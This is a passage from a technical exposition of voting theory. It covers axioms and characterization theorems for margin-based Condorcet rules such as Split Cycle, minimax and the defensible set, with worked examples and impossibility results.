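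One objection to this requirement is that it depends on pairwise ties. If the number of voters were always odd, the Smith set would never have exactly two members, so even the Smith set rule would fail the requirement. The main theorem does not depend on ties when there are at least five candidates. With up to four candidates and no ties, electing the uncovered set is also strategyproof.

The theorem also depends on the restriction to margin-based rules. A modified Smith set rule first removes every candidate whom all voters rank below the same other candidate, then takes the Smith set of those left. This rule is strategyproof too, but it is not margin-based. Reversing the two steps makes it manipulable. The theorem also needs the number of voters to vary. If there are always exactly n voters, a margin of n means that all voters agree, so the Pareto rule becomes margin-based and satisfies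 all the axioms.

The strongest practical objection is that the Smith set is often large. A committee that wants to use the sizes of the majorities to choose from a cycle has to accept some manipulation.

### Weakening Arrow's independence axiom

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is too strong because a new candidate can create a cycle. Holliday and Pacuit use an example like the following to show that changing one ballot can also create one.

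Three voters have the ballots abc, bac and cab. Candidate a beats both rivals, and there is no cycle, so it is reasonable for a to defeat b. The second voter then changes bac to bca by swapping a and c. No voter has changed their ranking of a and b, so IIA requires that a still defeat b. But the ballots now form Condorcet's cycle, in which equal treatment rules out any defeat.

Holliday and Pacuit's replacement, Coherent IIA, preserves a defeat only when the new election is no more cyclic with respect to the two candidates. Suppose x defeats y in a profile P. Then x must also defeat y in P′ if

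- P′ has the same voters, and each of them ranks x and y in the same order as in P; and
- one can get the margin graph of P′ from that of P by deleting any number of candidates other than x and y, and by deleting or reducing the margins of any number of arrows other than the one between x and y.

These changes can weaken or break a majority path from y back to x, but they cannot create or strengthen one. The axiom excludes reversing an arrow, because the new arrow might complete a cycle. It therefore does not apply to the swap in the example, which reverses the arrow between a and c.

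The Borda rule violates Coherent IIA because deleting other candidates can reverse its defeats, as it did for x and y in the four-voter election.

### Split Cycle as the most decisive rule

Holliday and Pacuit's 2021 theorem combines Coherent IIA with five other axioms for defeat relations.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Anonymity and neutrality | Defeats do not depend on the names of voters or candidates |
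| Availability | Every profile has an undefeated candidate |
| Upward homogeneity | If x defeats y, x still defeats y after every ballot is doubled |
| Two-candidate monotonicity | With two candidates, if x defeats y, x still defeats y after a voter moves x above y |
| Neutral reversal | Adding two exactly opposite ballots changes no defeat |
| Coherent IIA | Defeats survive the changes described above |

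Split Cycle satisfies all six axioms. If another rule satisfies them, every defeat under that rule is also a defeat under Split Cycle, so Split Cycle's winners are always among that rule's winners.

In a cycle that illustrates the proof, a beats b by 7, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 5. Split Cycle discards b's victory over c because it has the smallest margin. Suppose another rule satisfies the six axioms but lets b defeat c. Doubling every ballot makes the margins 14, 6 and 10, and b still defeats c. By coherent IIA, b must still defeat c after the two larger margins are reduced to 6. One can then arrange the ballots, adding opposite pairs if necessary, so that all three candidates are in symmetrical positions. By anonymity and neutrality, c then defeats a and a defeats b, which leaves no candidate undefeated and violates availability.

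The same argument does not rule out a's defeat of b. Making the three margins equal without changing a's margin of 7 would require increasing the other two, which Coherent IIA does not allow.

The general proof depends on majority defeat. Suppose x defeats y under the other rule but not under Split Cycle. The axioms imply the relation form of majority defeat, so x beats y head to head. Since Split Cycle doesn't count this victory as a defeat, its margin must be the smallest, or tied for smallest, in some majority cycle. The proof works by reducing that cycle to equal margins. If x could defeat y without beating y head to head, there might be no such cycle to reduce.

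The theorem only limits which defeats are possible. A rule under which nobody ever defeats anyone also satisfies the six axioms. So does a rule under which x defeats y only if x's margin over y is larger than the smallest margin in every cycle in the election, including cycles that do not contain x and y. The theorem selects Split Cycle only if one also wants as many defeats as the axioms allow, a preference that does not follow from any of the six.

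### Split Cycle as the only rule

Ding and colleagues replace that preference with two axioms. Coherent Defeat requires a majority victory to count as a defeat when no cycle contains both candidates. Positive Involvement in Defeat requires that if x does not defeat y, adding a voter who ranks y above x does not make x defeat y. Split Cycle is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms and the earlier six.

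The two new axioms alone imply that a rule must include every Split Cycle defeat. In the cycle with margins of 7, 3 and 5, one can add voters with the ballot cba to prove that a must defeat b.

| | Start | One cba ballot | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| b over c | 3 | 2 | 1 | tie |
| c over a | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

After three ballots are added, b no longer has a majority path to a, so Coherent Defeat requires a to defeat b. Each of the three new voters ranks b above a, so adding any one of them cannot have caused a to defeat b. Removing them one at a time therefore shows that a already defeated b at the start.

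The proof for any number of candidates works in the same way. Suppose x defeats y under Split Cycle by a margin of k. Every path from y back to x contains an arrow with a margin smaller than k. One chooses a minimal set of such arrows that blocks every path (a minimal cut) and adds a ballot that reverses all of them while ranking y above x. Because the cut is minimal, no arrow in it starts where another ends, so one ballot can reverse them all. Each new ballot lowers x's margin over y and every margin in the cut by 1. One repeats this until x leads y by only 2. Since all the margins are then even, any path back would have a strength of at least 2 and would cancel the defeat. So there is no path back, and Coherent Defeat applies.

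Ding and colleagues show that the characterization needs Coherent IIA, Coherent Defeat and Positive Involvement in Defeat. For example, the rule under which no candidate ever defeats another satisfies every axiom except Coherent Defeat. Availability is also necessary, because without it a rule could count every majority victory as a defeat.

They also prove a version for winning sets. Its involvement axiom requires a winner x to keep winning when a new voter ranks x above every candidate whom x does not beat, even if the voter ranks x below candidates whom x does beat. Split Cycle satisfies this axiom. If x beats a candidate, a single ballot can reduce x's lead to zero but cannot make that candidate beat x, so by majority defeat the candidate cannot defeat x. Positive Involvement in Defeat ensures that the other candidates do not defeat x either. Minimax also satisfies the involvement axiom,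 but it violates Coherent Defeat when it elects d in Profile 2.

Positive Involvement in Defeat is the most debatable of the added axioms. Beat Path and Ranked Pairs violate it, and so does the usual defeat relation for minimax. Suppose x's worst loss is to a by 2 votes and y's worst loss is to b by 2 votes. A new voter who ranks the candidates in the order b, y, x, a reduces x's worst loss to 1 and increases y's to 3, so x now defeats y under minimax, although the voter prefers y to x. Ding and colleagues think a ballot that ranks y above x gives no reason for x to defeat y. A defender of minimax can reply that the same ballot also ranks b above y. Holliday and Pacuit use this kind of reasoning themselves when they reject participation. Accepting it against participation but not against Positive Involvement in Defeat requires holding that a defeat concerns the two candidates directly and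 that only a path from the loser back to the winner can cancel it.

### Three candidates

With three candidates, much of this disagreement disappears. If there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a pairwise tie, the candidates form a cycle in which each has one win and one loss. Each candidate's worst loss is their only loss, and the only path back from a loser to a winner goes through the third candidate. The candidate with the smallest loss therefore wins whether one compares worst losses, discards the weakest victory in the cycle or compares paths. Condorcet proposed the same choice in 1785.

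Brandt and colleagues list minimax, Split Cycle, Beat Path, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny's rule among the rules that always choose the same winners when there are three candidates, even with ties. Dodgson's and Young's rules also choose these winners if they are defined in terms of making a candidate unbeaten. Rules that ignore the sizes of majorities, such as Copeland's, elect all three candidates in a cycle.

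Brandt and colleagues also give a reason to prefer this common answer. For three candidates, every homogeneous, Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids the no-show paradox refines minimax, meaning that it elects only candidates whom minimax also elects. If the rule must also be continuous, only minimax remains.

Continuity rules out the other refinements because it stops a rule from breaking minimax ties. Suppose a beats b by 3, b beats c by 1 and c beats a by 1. Minimax elects a and c, while leximin elects a alone. Adding one voter with the ballot cab to many copies of this profile gives c the smallest loss, so any refinement of minimax must elect c alone. By continuity, one extra voter in a huge electorate can only break an existing tie, so c must also win in the original profile.

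With three candidates, a refinement of minimax that satisfies majority defeat can differ from minimax only when two or more candidates in a cycle share the smallest loss. If any candidate is unbeaten, minimax elects exactly the unbeaten ones, and the choice form prevents a refinement from dropping any of them. If all three are beaten, they form a cycle, and a refinement can drop a candidate only if minimax elects more than one.

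In 2025, Holliday and Pacuit derived Condorcet's method for three candidates in a different way, by extending May's theorem on majority rule. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* reports that one of the axioms they added is Immunity to Spoilers. If a would win without b, and a beats b, then adding b must not make a lose unless b wins. A supporter of the Borda rule would reject this axiom, but the result is useful to people who accept majority rule for two candidates and want to know how far it extends.

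### Elections with four or five finalists

With four candidates, those with the fewest losses may not be those with the smallest losses. Suppose a beats b by 11 and c by 5, b beats c by 7 and d by 1, c beats d by 3, and d beats a by 9. Minimax, Split Cycle, Beat Path and Ranked Pairs all elect d, whose two losses are by 3 and 1. Copeland's rule elects a and b, because they have two wins each while c and d have one.

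*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* defends a rule meant for elections like Alaska's, where four finalists compete in the general election. The rule elects the candidate with the most wins and, if several tie, the one with the smallest loss. In this example it elects a, who lost by 9, over b, who lost by 11. The rule is attractive mainly because voters can understand it easily.

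The characterization starts from the idea that if there is no Condorcet winner, the candidate who comes closest to being one should win. Closeness can be measured in several ways, such as by how many results a candidate must reverse or by how many times voters must change their minds. In one example, candidate a needs to reverse only one result, but that takes five voters changing their minds about a and d. Candidate d needs to reverse two results, but three changes of mind are enough. The paper therefore assumes only a fairly uncontroversial condition under which one candidate is closer than another, and uses further principles to settle the remaining cases. Among margin-based rules for up to four candidates, only the proposed rule satisfies these axioms. The theorem covers only elections in which no two margins are equal.

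Four finalists play six contests, so at least one of them has no more than one loss, but five play ten, and all of them can have two wins and two losses. Suppose that happens, and a loses by 1 and 19 while b loses by 3 and 5. The paper's rule elects a if no finalist has a smaller loss, because reversing that one result would give a more wins than anyone else. Comparing worst losses would favour b instead. Two more axioms, including Immunity to Spoilers, single out the version of the rule that uses the smallest loss. Anyone who objects to electing a because of its loss by 19 would have to reject at least one of the axioms.

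### The defensible set

The four-finalist rule is simple, but it violates positive involvement. If four voters who rank a first and d second join the example with four candidates, d now beats a by 5, b by 3 and c by 1, so d is the Condorcet winner and must win alone. Adding voters who rank a first has therefore made a lose.

Holliday (2024), in *The defensible set and a new impossibility theorem in voting*, describes which candidates a rule can elect without this problem. A candidate x is defensible if, whenever some y beats x, some z beats y by at least as large a margin. If a majority wants to replace x with y, supporters of x can answer that the same reasoning would justify replacing y with z. In the example, a is not defensible, because d beats a by 9 and no candidate beats d by more than 3.

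If ballots are strict and complete, every rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency and positive involvement elects only defensible candidates. This follows from the principle behind the short proof of Moulin's theorem. If voters can rank candidates equally, margins can have different parities, and Holliday's proof then needs the stronger axiom that only unbeaten candidates win when there are any.

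Every unbeaten candidate is defensible, so this restriction never conflicts with majority defeat. The rule that elects the whole defensible set satisfies both axioms, but it can elect a Condorcet loser. In Profile 2, the Condorcet loser d is defensible because a, b and c each beat d by only 1 and each lose to another candidate by 3.

With four candidates and no ties or equal margins, there are 1,920 possible patterns of victories and relative margins. Holliday counted how many of these patterns produce several winners.

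| | Patterns with several winners | Average number of winners |
|---|---|---|
| Smith set | 960 | 2.38 |
| Copeland | 960 | 1.63 |
| Defensible set | 598 | 1.36 |
| Split Cycle | 104 | 1.05 |
| Minimax | 0 | 1 |

Holliday proves that no rule satisfies Condorcet consistency, positive involvement, the Condorcet loser criterion and resolvability if its winners depend only on who beats whom and on which margins are larger than others. Resolvability is a precise form of the requirement that ties be rare. In one version, it must be possible to break any tie among the winners by adding one voter. In another, the proportion of profiles with several winners must approach zero as the number of voters grows.

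For such a rule, resolvability implies that exactly one candidate wins whenever there are no ties or equal margins. If several candidates won, replacing each voter with four copies would keep the margins in the same order but make the gaps between them too large for one new voter to change that order. No single voter could then break the tie, which would violate resolvability.

The rest of the proof uses five margin graphs for four candidates. In the starting graph only a and d are defensible.

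- Suppose d wins there. Adding voters who rank d first leads to a second graph, where d must still win. But one can also reach the second graph from a third, in which only b and d are defensible and d is a Condorcet loser. Candidate b must win in the third graph, and the voters one adds to get from there to the second all rank b first, so b must win in the second graph too.
- Suppose a wins instead. Adding voters who rank a first leads to a fourth graph, where a must still win. One can also reach it from a fifth graph, in which only d is defensible, by adding voters who rank d first. So d must win in the fourth graph as well.

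Both cases require two different candidates to be the only winner of the same election.

Dropping one of the four requirements is often enough to make the rest compatible. Ranked Pairs violates positive involvement, minimax violates the Condorcet loser criterion, and Split Cycle violates resolvability. Holliday left open whether a rule could satisfy all four requirements by using more information than the order of the margins.

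### Which conflicts remain with several winners

Split Cycle avoids Holliday's impossibility result because it sometimes elects several candidates even when all the margins differ. Allowing several winners also resolves one of the conflicts that Holliday and colleagues found between expansion consistency and choosing a single winner.

With four or more candidates, stability for winners conflicts with electing exactly one candidate whenever all the margins differ. The theorem assumes only a weak form of expansion consistency: if x would win without y, and would be the sole winner in a two-candidate election against y, then x must still win when y joins. For rules that follow the majority in two-candidate elections, this weak form is the same as stability. With up to three candidates, minimax, Ranked Pairs, Beat Path and Split Cycle satisfy all the conditions. With four or more, a rule can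 satisfy the weak form if it may elect several candidates even when all the margins differ, as Split Cycle and the Smith set rule do.

Another theorem by Holliday and colleagues shows that allowing several winners does not remove every conflict. It concerns the condition that adding a candidate must not increase the number of winners if the new candidate would lose a two-candidate election to someone who was already winning. This condition allows ties of any size, but no anonymous and neutral rule that elects a single winner in every untied two-candidate election can satisfy both it and weak expansion consistency. The conflict first arises with six candidates, and they found it using a SAT solver.

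One step in the simpler proof for seven candidates shows why the winning set has to grow. Suppose c is the only winner, and we add a candidate d who loses to c head to head. By expansion consistency, c keeps winning. But d also forms a symmetrical three-candidate cycle with b and c, in which all three must win, and d beats all the other candidates. If we add those candidates back one at a time, expansion consistency requires d to keep winning, so there are now two winners, c and d.

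A supporter of expansion consistency can accept this larger set of winners, because c is still in it before the tiebreak. A committee that has to fill one position might be less willing to hold a lottery that includes a candidate who lost to the previous sole winner.

Condorcet consistency still conflicts with reinforcement, and it still conflicts with participation when voters judge a winning set by its best or worst member. Strong stability still conflicts with the Schwartz criterion. Strategyproofness becomes possible for margin-based rules that satisfy Brandt and Lederer's other conditions, but only if the rules ignore the sizes of the majorities, which excludes Split Cycle and minimax.
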